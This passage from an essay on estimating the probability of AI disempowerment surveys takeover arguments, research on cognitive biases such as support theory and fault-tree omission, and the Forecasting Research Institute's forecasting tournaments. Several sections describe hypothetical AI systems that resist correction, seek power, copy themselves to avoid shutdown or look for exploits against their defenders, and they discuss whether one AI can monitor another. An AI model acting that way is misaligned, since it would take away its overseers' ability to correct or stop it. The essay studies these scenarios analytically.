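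Christiano's essay is itself a warning, however, and people have been responding to warnings. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* notes that recent incidents, in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, prompted companies and officials to try to change how developers work. It is more optimistic about this than its author was a year earlier, because the dangers now look more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. But it still gives developers only about a 30% chance of identifying and stopping a rogue superintelligence in time.

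That 30% applies to a system that is trying not to be stopped. Most missed effects of AI, like the damage caused by CFCs, would not come from something that was trying to avoid detection or correction. Applying a low chance of correction to every missed effect assumes that AI systems will cause all of them and resist correction.

### A smooth start and a bad end

The five steps don't explain why an effect that planners overlooked would be permanent. Raymond Arnold gives a reason in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, which he wrote for people who expect humanity to muddle through.

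Arnold grants for the sake of argument that early superintelligence is somewhat friendly, that experiments on weaker systems are informative, and that defences detect and stop any AI that tries to improve itself explosively. In this scenario, Earth even becomes a protected zone, but nobody fully solves alignment, and no single government or AI is in charge of everything.

Arnold thinks people would still probably lose. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, so there would soon be many kinds, and at least one kind would try to take as many resources as it could. Its descendants would do the same, and those that took the most would become the most common. At first there would be enough for everybody, because most of the solar system is unused. Once the unused resources ran out, AI systems that left some for people would be at a disadvantage. AI systems might also think hundreds or thousands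 of times faster than people, so they would experience thousands of years of evolution in a few decades.

Arnold guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years of the smooth transition, and considers 80 years very unrealistic. Some might instead upload their minds to computers, not entirely by choice, or flee into deep space. Arnold is moderately confident in this guess but admits to "tons of model uncertainty".

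If the argument is right, a decade of peaceful progress would be very weak evidence that later decades will go well. The argument also makes it more plausible that a missed effect would be permanent, since nobody could easily reverse the spread of minds that copied themselves and thought much faster than people.

The weak point is the claim that one greedy kind of AI is enough. The friendlier systems would start out with more resources, and Arnold already assumes that they can stop a sudden takeover. Arnold agrees that they would probably see the danger coming and could build a permanent safeguard if they acted while still dominant. If they waited even a year, they might have changed too much to care. So the prediction depends on whether they would act in time, and nobody has much evidence about that. One reader also pointed out that if it is possible to defend a region of space completely,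 the losers in this competition would survive, though without the rest of the universe.

Another reader made much the same point about steam engines as Cowen makes about printing, and argued that any detailed plan made in 1712 for a permanently good future would have failed and probably made things worse. The reader therefore preferred to deal with problems as they arose, and worried more about who would hold the power needed to enforce a permanent safeguard.

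Arnold largely accepted the point about steam and added examples of attempts to improve the industrial age that backfired. One was communism. Another, according to Arnold, was the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton that was supposed to make slavery less harsh but made it more profitable, which led to more slavery. Arnold still thought people could rule out some plans in advance, even if they couldn't foresee everything.

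These examples show that plans to prevent disaster also have unforeseen effects. A worldwide halt to AI, or a powerful authority to police it, would change the world in ways nobody could fully predict, and some of those changes might be permanent. Anyone who accepts the missed-consequence argument against building AI has to apply it to the alternatives too.

### What pessimists may have missed

The same argument applies to pessimists. They can't foresee everything either, so they should expect to have missed at least one safeguard that could protect people or obstacle that could stop an AI. If there are 20 of these and a pessimist has a 10% chance of overlooking each, they have an 88% chance of overlooking at least one. If each also has a 5% chance of being enough to prevent disaster, there is a 10% chance that the pessimist has overlooked one that would be enough.

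*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* ignores long lists of worries, partly because anyone could answer with an equally long list of reasons for optimism. One reader agreed that the arguments for doom were incomplete or bad, but replied that the arguments for survival were just as flawed. The reader compared the debate to people arguing, before the engine was invented, about whether a person could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour. The answer would have depended on details about the engineering and the driver that nobody had yet.

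If neither side knows anything else, the two arguments are equally good, and neither should change anyone's estimate much. A pessimist needs a reason to think that missed dangers matter more than missed safeguards.

Roman Yampolskiy, whose P(doom) is 99.99%, argues that people could keep up with AI's attacks for a while but not indefinitely. He says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* that defenders have an infinite surface to protect, while "attackers only need to find one exploit". Nielsen, like MIRI, doesn't expect people to anticipate a superintelligence's moves.

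Deliberately searching for flaws can make finding one much more likely. If 100 defences each have an independent 1% chance of containing an unnoticed flaw, an accident that tests one at random has a 1% chance of hitting a flaw, while an attacker who can examine all 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The chance of finding a missed safeguard doesn't rise in the same way unless somebody looks for safeguards just as hard.

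Defenders can also search for flaws. Barak agrees that a much more intelligent player could predict its opponent's strategy and use moves the opponent doesn't know exist. But he argues that if intelligence depends on computing power, and responsible people have much more of it than attackers, the defenders can often win. If they found and fixed 90% of the flaws first, the attacker's chance in the example would fall from 63% to about 10%. This assumes that the defenders' AI systems are on their side. Barak thinks today's systems are, because they fail by misunderstanding a task or pursuing it too eagerly rather than by secretly working towards some other goal, so one system can usefully monitor another. He accepts that this could change as AI becomes more capable.

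Missed obstacles also favour the optimists. Whereas a missed safeguard, such as a new law or a better test, helps only if somebody discovers it in time, an obstacle can prevent a disaster without anyone knowing about it. The air would have radiated its energy away in 1945 even if Bethe had never done the calculation. An AI's plan might similarly fail because some machine was harder to build than the AI had expected.

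Yampolskiy's reply is therefore strong if AI systems will look for ways to defeat people, and irrelevant otherwise. Whether they will depends on the goals that training gives them. MIRI and its critics already disagree about those goals, and the argument that a consequence will be missed can't settle that disagreement.

Yampolskiy says that controlling superintelligence means creating "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs", and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Hardly anyone would expect that to succeed, but it is necessary only if every bug would be fatal. Fridman objected that making a system do something unintended is very different from making it destroy civilisation. Yampolskiy answered that the damage would be proportional to what the system could do. That is a good reason to expect the worst failures of a more capable system to be more damaging,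 but it doesn't show that most of its failures would be catastrophic. Most faults in a nuclear power station do no damage, even though the station can do far more damage than a car.

His figure also leaves little room for mistakes in his reasoning. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, he says he doesn't put the probability at 100% because one of his arguments might be wrong. If humanity would have an even chance of surviving in that case, he must be at least 99.98% sure that his argument is sound to reach 99.99%. He expects any complex piece of software to contain a bug, so he should hesitate to claim that a long argument about the future almost certainly contains no mistakes.

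### Would it condemn every invention?

The simplest objection comes from the economics writer Noah Smith (2025), who says in *My thoughts on AI safety* that people can argue for unforeseen catastrophe from many technologies. Synthetic biology might kill everyone, social media might make societies collapse, and video games might be so absorbing that people stop having children. Universal literacy and lower child mortality may already have put humanity on course to dwindle away by leading people to have fewer children. Smith writes that early humans would have remained hunter-gatherers if they had been too afraid of what agriculture might do.

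AI Impacts lists similar objections to a related argument, which holds that AI will have large impacts and that large impacts raise the chance of large risks. Electricity has a very large impact, but people don't treat power companies as a threat to human survival. Small actions can also have large long-run effects, so the same reasoning might imply that people should never leave the house. A fuller version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), avoids this problem by concluding only that AI development is especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

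Smith's objection is decisive against the argument as it stands. Agriculture, writing, printing and electricity all had many large and lasting effects, and nobody foresaw them all. If the argument's five steps were enough, people before each of these inventions should have expected it to end human control, and they would have been wrong every time. The record also allows a rough estimate of the risk from AI. If people missed, say, 200 important effects of earlier inventions and none was fatal, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next missed effect about a 0.5% chance of being fatal. If AI has 20 important effects and we have a 10% chance of missing each, we should expect to miss two, so the risk is about 1%.

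Someone who wants a higher figure has to explain why AI's missed effects are more likely to be fatal than those of earlier inventions. One reasonable answer is that AI may change the world much faster, leaving less time for correction. It may also take over the work of noticing and fixing problems, as Christiano fears. And no earlier invention could look for ways around the people trying to control it. Smith himself has become more worried about AI. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) says that humanity's destiny is now mostly out of its hands, although in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* he attributes the gloomy tone partly to a sick pet rabbit.

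If those differences made a missed effect ten times as likely to be fatal as the historical record suggests, the fatal share would be 5% and the risk would be about 10%. For disempowerment to be more likely than not, about a third of all missed effects would have to be fatal, or more if misses are correlated. The missed-consequence argument can justify near-certainty that AI will surprise people in some important way, and it gives them a good reason to prefer reversible steps. But it can't by itself justify a probability of permanent disempowerment above a few per cent. A person whose estimate is much higher must be relying on evidence about how AI systems will behave.

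## Allowing for possibilities nobody has listed

Forecasters who accept that AI will bring surprises still have to decide how far to move their estimates, and the missed-consequence argument doesn't supply a number. To account for possibilities they haven't thought of, they can allow for the chance that their whole argument is wrong, or add an "anything else" category to their list. Either way, they have very little to guide their choice of figure, and experiments suggest that people give the "anything else" category too low a probability.

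### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. The catastrophe could happen with the argument sound, or it could happen with the argument flawed. Those two cases can't both occur and they cover everything, so their probabilities add up to the total:

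P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

In the example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Even a proof that something is impossible leaves some risk, because the proof might be wrong.

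The same formula applies to estimates of the danger from AI. An optimist's argument might give a 0.1% risk, with a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 20% risk if it is. A pessimist's argument might give a 95% risk, with a 30% chance of a flaw and a 10% risk in that case.

Optimist: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.1%

Pessimist: 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 10% = 69.5%

The pessimist's estimate was at first 950 times the optimist's and is now about 33 times the optimist's. Ord and his co-authors wrote about very small risks, where almost any mistake pushes the estimate up, but they note that doubt about an argument similarly lowers a very high estimate.

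Even careful arguments can be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers can also be wrong without being retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Mistakes in the underlying theory can do more damage. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. He was wrong partly because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay. Arguments about AI contain few calculations that anyone could check, and each of the main ones has well-informed opponents, so a 10% or 30% chance of a serious flaw is not excessive.

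### The fallback figure

Once a person has decided how likely their argument is to be flawed, they only have to choose the fallback, which is the probability that AI will disempower humanity if the argument is flawed.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Optimist's total | Pessimist's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 69.5% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 93.5% |

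The optimist's total depends almost entirely on the fallback. With a fallback of 20%, about 96% of the total comes from the case in which the optimist's argument is wrong, and the detailed argument for 0.1% contributes only the other 4%. The pessimist's total is at least 66.5% whatever the fallback, but the pessimist's estimate of humanity's chance of avoiding disempowerment depends heavily on it. A fallback of 10% raises that chance from 5% to 30.5%, and 27 of those 30.5 percentage points come from the case in which the argument for doom fails.

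Ord and colleagues consider the fallback the hardest part of the formula to estimate. An argument that something is safe can be flawed even though the thing is safe, as their main example shows. Before an American particle collider began operating, physicists had argued that it couldn't destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays had long caused similar collisions and the Earth, the Moon and the stars were still there. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would have been left to notice if such a collision had destroyed the Earth, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. When they corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, compared with an upper limit of two in a billion in an influential earlier analysis.

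Much of the disagreement is over whether flaws in arguments about AI would be equally harmless. When Yudkowsky and Englander argued over MIRI's model, they were in effect disagreeing about the fallback, and the formula doesn't determine which of them is right. Someone who falls back on a reference class has to choose which one to use. The optimist's total stays the same if the class is past inventions, which gives 0.1%, but rises to about 10% if the class is species that met a more capable one, which gives close to 100%.

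Adding arguments for a conclusion can reduce the chance that it is wrong, provided they don't share a weakness. A safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, gave physical reasons to expect any black holes it made to evaporate almost at once. In case that was wrong, the study added two more arguments. One concerned the black holes' electric charge. The other was that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

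Optimists about AI have several arguments too: that killing everyone is physically difficult, that companies will adopt AI slowly, and that engineers can build safer designs. If each had an independent 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a thousand. A fallback estimate of 20% for that case would add only 0.02 percentage points to the risk. But all three arguably assume that AI won't become capable enough to get around whatever people put in its way. If that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the same fallback estimate adds one percentage point.

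One objection is that the formula would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel. People can describe how AI might end human control, so the same reply can't be used to dismiss the risk from AI. The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it, since that paper's argument could be wrong. But even if there were a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the report's one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

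### Out of sight, out of mind

The other way to allow for unlisted possibilities is to end a list with "anything else". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 experiment that tested how well people judge the size of that category. The experiment used a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to show how a system can fail. This one showed why a car might not start.

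A group of 93 students saw a tree with six branches for kinds of cause (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 failures each would account for. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The researchers told them that the categories shown probably didn't cover every possibility. If these groups had allowed for what was missing, their estimates for "all other problems" would have been higher than the first group's by the amount that group gave to the missing branches. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, 13 of whom saw the full tree and 16 a pruned one.

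| Who answered, and what was missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What "other" should have been | Share of the missing probability moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students; battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

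People assigned the rest of the missing probability to the causes they could still see. Students whose tree left out the starting system and the ignition raised the battery's share from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought cars were less likely to fail to start. A short list of dangers can therefore make the total danger look smaller and distort how people divide it up.

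Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems harsh, since on the same pruned tree the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability and the students moved 16%. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully. According to *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), the bias arises mainly because causes missing from the page don't come to mind, and to a lesser extent because people are unsure which category a cause belongs in. The experiment's correct figures were just the full-tree group's answers, not records of why cars break down, so the results show that people are inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth.

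This bias could push an estimate of AI risk in either direction, depending on which list is longer. An optimist who has found an answer to each of three dangers may assign too little probability to a fourth that nobody has described, while a pessimist who has rejected every known proposal for controlling AI may assign too little to one that nobody has invented. The case for 90% that allows 10% for good surprises has this form, because it puts all the surprises into one small category. Experience seems to reduce the bias, but nobody has experience with superintelligence.

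### Naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Listing the cases an event includes, which they called unpacking, makes the event seem more likely, and unpacking the alternative makes the event seem less likely. In an example from *Generating Support* (Eva and Brooks, 1999), people asked how likely a randomly chosen person is to die of natural causes give a higher figure if the question mentions heart disease, pneumonia and lung cancer, although the answer should be the same.

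Doctors in one study gave a group of possible diagnoses a higher total probability when some of them were named than when all were left under "none of the above". In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young actress with pain in her lower right abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". They gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two further diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, though together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The probability given to gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

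The effect also appears when each person considers only one outcome. In Tel Aviv, 52 doctors read about a man who had just had a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four averages added up to 164%, and every group overestimated its outcome compared with the medical literature. But when 149 medical students each estimated either the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay or his chance of dying during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. This is because people exaggerate the possibilities a question spells out relative to those it leaves vague, rather than every possibility it asks about.

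How possibilities are described can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. 20% said yes when the case notes mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32% when the notes also mentioned several more serious conditions.

People would therefore probably give a higher probability if asked whether AI will end human control "through a cyberattack, an engineered disease, a gradual handover of decisions or in some other way" than if the question left out the list. They would probably give a lower one if the question listed ways humanity could survive, such as treaties, better tests and simpler AI systems that watch the dangerous ones. The AI Impacts surveys may contain an example, since the median was higher when the question named a cause. People who have spent years describing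 how AI could kill everyone, or how society will absorb it, have in effect been listing possibilities for only one side.

In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that detail can also make an event seem less likely, because a complicated description is harder to take in. This was especially so when people were already thinking of the cases listed. A long list of takeover scenarios might therefore make takeover seem less likely to readers who already know them. Eva and Brooks think it is partly reasonable for a list of examples to raise people's estimates, because the list suggests that the category is large. For example, someone who had never considered engineered diseases learns something when a survey mentions them.

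Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking down broad categories and comparing possibilities described in similar detail. For AI, that means describing the ways people might keep control as fully as the ways they might lose it before estimating a probability. This removes an imbalance between the two lists but can't show how much is missing from both.

### A separate allowance for unforeseen risks

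Some writers give unforeseen dangers a probability of their own. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers of human origin. Michael Dickens reproduces these estimates in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*. A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" only 0.1%, about a thirtieth of Ord's figure for unforeseen dangers, but at least ten times what it gave any known danger except AI.

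These allowances cover dangers of every kind, so adding Ord's 1 in 30 to an estimate for AI would be a mistake. An unknown way for AI to cause a catastrophe belongs in his 1 in 10 for AI. An unknown danger from another technology might slightly reduce the chance that AI ends human control, because that danger could end human control first.

Dickens argues that unknown risks might be greater than all the known ones. He cites Ord's observation that scientists in 1930 who tried to list the coming century's dangers would have missed most of those that worry people now, because nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission, engineered a gene or built an electronic computer. Even after 1945, almost 40 years passed before anyone realised that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter. In Ord's table, natural dangers such as asteroids have the lowest probabilities, most of the dangers that people created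 in the twentieth century come next, and dangers from future technology have the highest. If this trend continues, the worst dangers are ones nobody has discovered yet.

Dickens is at most 50% confident in this argument and discusses four objections to it. The one he finds compelling is that AI might matter more than any unknown danger because it could change who controls the future. A friendly superintelligence might also protect people from dangers they had never thought of.

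Another objection is that new dangers look worse because people know less about them. Someone who didn't know that humanity had gone 2,000 centuries without a fatal asteroid might think an asteroid was likely to cause extinction. Dickens replies that today's technology has no precedent, so most of that long record doesn't apply, and that the United States and the Soviet Union nearly started a nuclear war more than once. But his trend consists mostly of Ord's judgements. Only the natural dangers have a long record, and the high figures at the recent end come mainly from AI and engineered pandemics, the two dangers people dispute most, so little of the trend would remain if Ord has overestimated those.

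One objection is that people may already know all the important kinds of danger. Dickens tried to write a complete list and gave up after about a dozen categories, including a worldwide loss of the desire to have children. A reader suggested that Ord's categories are broad enough to cover most possibilities, but added that they may contain unknown dangers, including new ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. The last objection is that people will take such risks more seriously by the time new ones appear. Dickens reports that this was Ord's main reason for not setting his allowance higher.

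People who have records of past cases can estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing. The chance is roughly the share of recorded cases whose kind has appeared only once. If engineers have recorded 50 accidents with AI systems, and 10 of them had a cause that appears nowhere else in the record, the next accident has about a 20% chance of having a new cause. This assumes that future accidents will come from the same mixture as past ones, which is reasonable for next year's software agents but doubtful for a superintelligence. The method also doesn't estimate how bad the new kind of accident would be.

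### When nobody can complete the list

Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so assigning them requires a list of outcomes that covers everything. For P(doom), two outcomes are enough, because the disaster either happens or it doesn't. Possibilities that nobody has thought of are already included in one or the other. They make the probability hard to judge, but people can still give a number.

Unlisted possibilities cause more trouble for people deciding what to do. The standard method is to calculate an action's expected value by multiplying the probability of each outcome by how good or bad that outcome would be, then adding up the results. A person can give "something else" a 30% probability, but can't say how good or bad it would be without some idea of what it contains. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, calls this problem unawareness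 and thinks it makes the standard method unsuitable for impartial altruists, people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. Followers of Knightian norms also won't give some outcomes a probability, but they can at least name those outcomes.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the argument in three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need reason to expect that a version of themselves who had the same evidence but reasoned ideally would judge its total consequences better. Second, they can't form that expectation if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, their understanding is too coarse, because the consequences extend across the whole future and far beyond the Earth. The paper concludes that an impartial altruist has no justification for preferring any action to any other. DiGiovanni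 has applied this argument to attempts to reduce the risk from AI.

Suppose the known effects of a safety project are worth +10, and its unknown effects could reasonably be worth anything from −50 to +50. The project is then worth between −40 and +60, so nobody can say whether it is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. One reply is that the unknown effects should cancel out on average, which leaves +10. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which direction they point is no reason to assume they balance exactly, and that discovering any new consequence would upset the balance. One reader responded that a person who learns which way the balance has tipped can update the estimate. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions and that it is unclear how to weigh it.

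Critics also argue that hunches about what will help only need to be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni doubts that they are, partly because they depend on which possibilities happen to come to mind. The fault-tree experiments give some support to that worry, although the mechanics' answers suggest that knowledge reduces the problem.

*The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear how coarse a person's understanding has to be before they must stop trusting their best guess. Its example is a button that would certainly be catastrophic overall, which anyone would be justified in not pressing. In real choices, people know less than this but are not completely ignorant. DiGiovanni's conclusion requires their understanding to be too coarse in every such choice, even though it is hard to say how coarse is too coarse. The question has attracted enough interest for the Effective Altruism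 Forum to hold a competition for critiques.

Even if DiGiovanni is right, his conclusion doesn't change estimates of AI risk. A person could be confident that a project would lower the probability of disempowerment from 20% to 19% and still be clueless about whether that would make the universe better over billions of years. Most people who worry about AI would be satisfied with that reduction, because they care about their families, their countries and the next few generations. DiGiovanni accepts that values such as honesty and compassion can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences.

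### Whether unawareness favours delay

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, agreed with part of DiGiovanni's argument but concluded from it that humanity shouldn't attempt the transition to advanced AI now. In Dai's view, stopping AI development would change the world less than any alternative, so its effects would be the easiest to predict and steer, and the least likely to include an unforeseen complication. People could then look patiently for the considerations they are missing, and go ahead only when they seemed to have found all the most important ones.

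This is persuasive over a decade or two, since a world without superintelligence would resemble the present much more closely than a world with it. Delay also keeps a choice open, because people can resume development after a halt but can't regain control once they have lost it. The advantage is less clear over longer periods, because a long halt would also have unforeseen effects. DiGiovanni's argument is about the whole future, so by his standards nobody can compare the total consequences of stopping with those of other actions.

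Dai's plan also needs a way to tell when the search is finished, and people's sense that a list is nearly complete is a poor guide. The students whose fault tree was missing half its contents still gave "all other problems" only 14% or 23%. A better sign might be how often new considerations turn up. If researchers searched for 20 years and found nothing important, that would be some evidence that little was left to find, while a major discovery every few months would be a reason to keep waiting. DiGiovanni similarly suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where such discoveries have been rare and in fields where they have been common, to see which methods still work as surprises become more frequent.

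## What happened when opposing forecasters argued, and who has been right so far

People can also argue with someone who disagrees to look for considerations they have missed. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people with opposing views about AI to do this in 2022 and 2023. It has since compared some of the 2022 forecasts with what happened.

### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

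In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report median estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The ratios of these medians suggest that experts expected about a quarter of such catastrophes to kill everyone, and superforecasters a little under a fifth. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether anyone would survive it.

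*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. The researchers find this easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views than if they were methodically weighing evidence about the distant future. On that explanation, participants looked for confirmation more freely when no result could embarrass them for decades. As support, the researchers note that strong believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. The same people also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

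The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts is weak evidence of bias. Someone with good reasons to think AI would become deadly in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Misjudging other people's forecasts is a clearer mistake, but it is a mistake about people's opinions, not about AI.

Critics gave the simpler explanation that the participants had hardly argued. Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had never heard the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside dozens of other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI advances were hype, and that he was unprepared to argue with them. Another, Damien Laird, noticed that his team posted fewer comments over the months.

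### Eight weeks of closer argument

The institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to learn why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, who worked on AI safety or were other researchers with a strong knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of these concerned participants.

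The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The two groups debated on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count, so the estimates cover only some forms of disempowerment.

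| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. The discussions contributed little to this modest narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave the reaction of governments and the public to GPT-4 as their reason. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because so many leading figures had signed a public warning. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing mistake.

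Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey afterwards, people on each side listed the other side's best arguments, and these lists largely matched the ones that side had written for itself. But the concerned group's own list began with the point that survival requires many things to go right, which is also central to MIRI's case, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that it was missing from the sceptics' version. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one participant making that point, so the sceptics may not have heard it often.

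The project is good evidence against the idea that superforecasters give low estimates only because nobody has explained the danger to them. These sceptics spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. But the 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so the project can't show how well argument works on less committed people.

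### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each, a participant gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The organisers then calculated the participant's implied chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

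They scored each crux by its value of information, which measures how far a person expects the answer to move their estimate. Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance, and thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. A simple version of the score is the average size of the change:

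0.35 × 8 points + 0.65 × 4.3 points = 5.6 points

The organisers used a logarithmic version, because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%.

The possible rises and falls in Alice's estimate must balance when weighted by their probabilities, because otherwise she should change the estimate now. This limits how much anyone can expect to be persuaded. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be above 0.1%.

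A separate score, the value of discrimination, measures how much the answer to a question is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts. The table gives the median answers for six of the questions. Each number is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not average to the group's overall estimate.

| What might happen by 2030 | Chance that it does: concerned / sceptics | Concerned estimate if it does / doesn't | Sceptics' estimate if it does / doesn't |
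|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year or more | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
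| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would be greatly reassured if at least three of five alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. This made it the question most likely to push the groups further apart. Two of the five researchers, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, remain very worried. Unless one of them halves his estimate, all of the other three would have to do so to reach three.

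Several events that people often argue about would not change the median person's forecast in either group. These include faster American economic growth, a law requiring tests before AI systems are released, and AI writing popular apps by itself.

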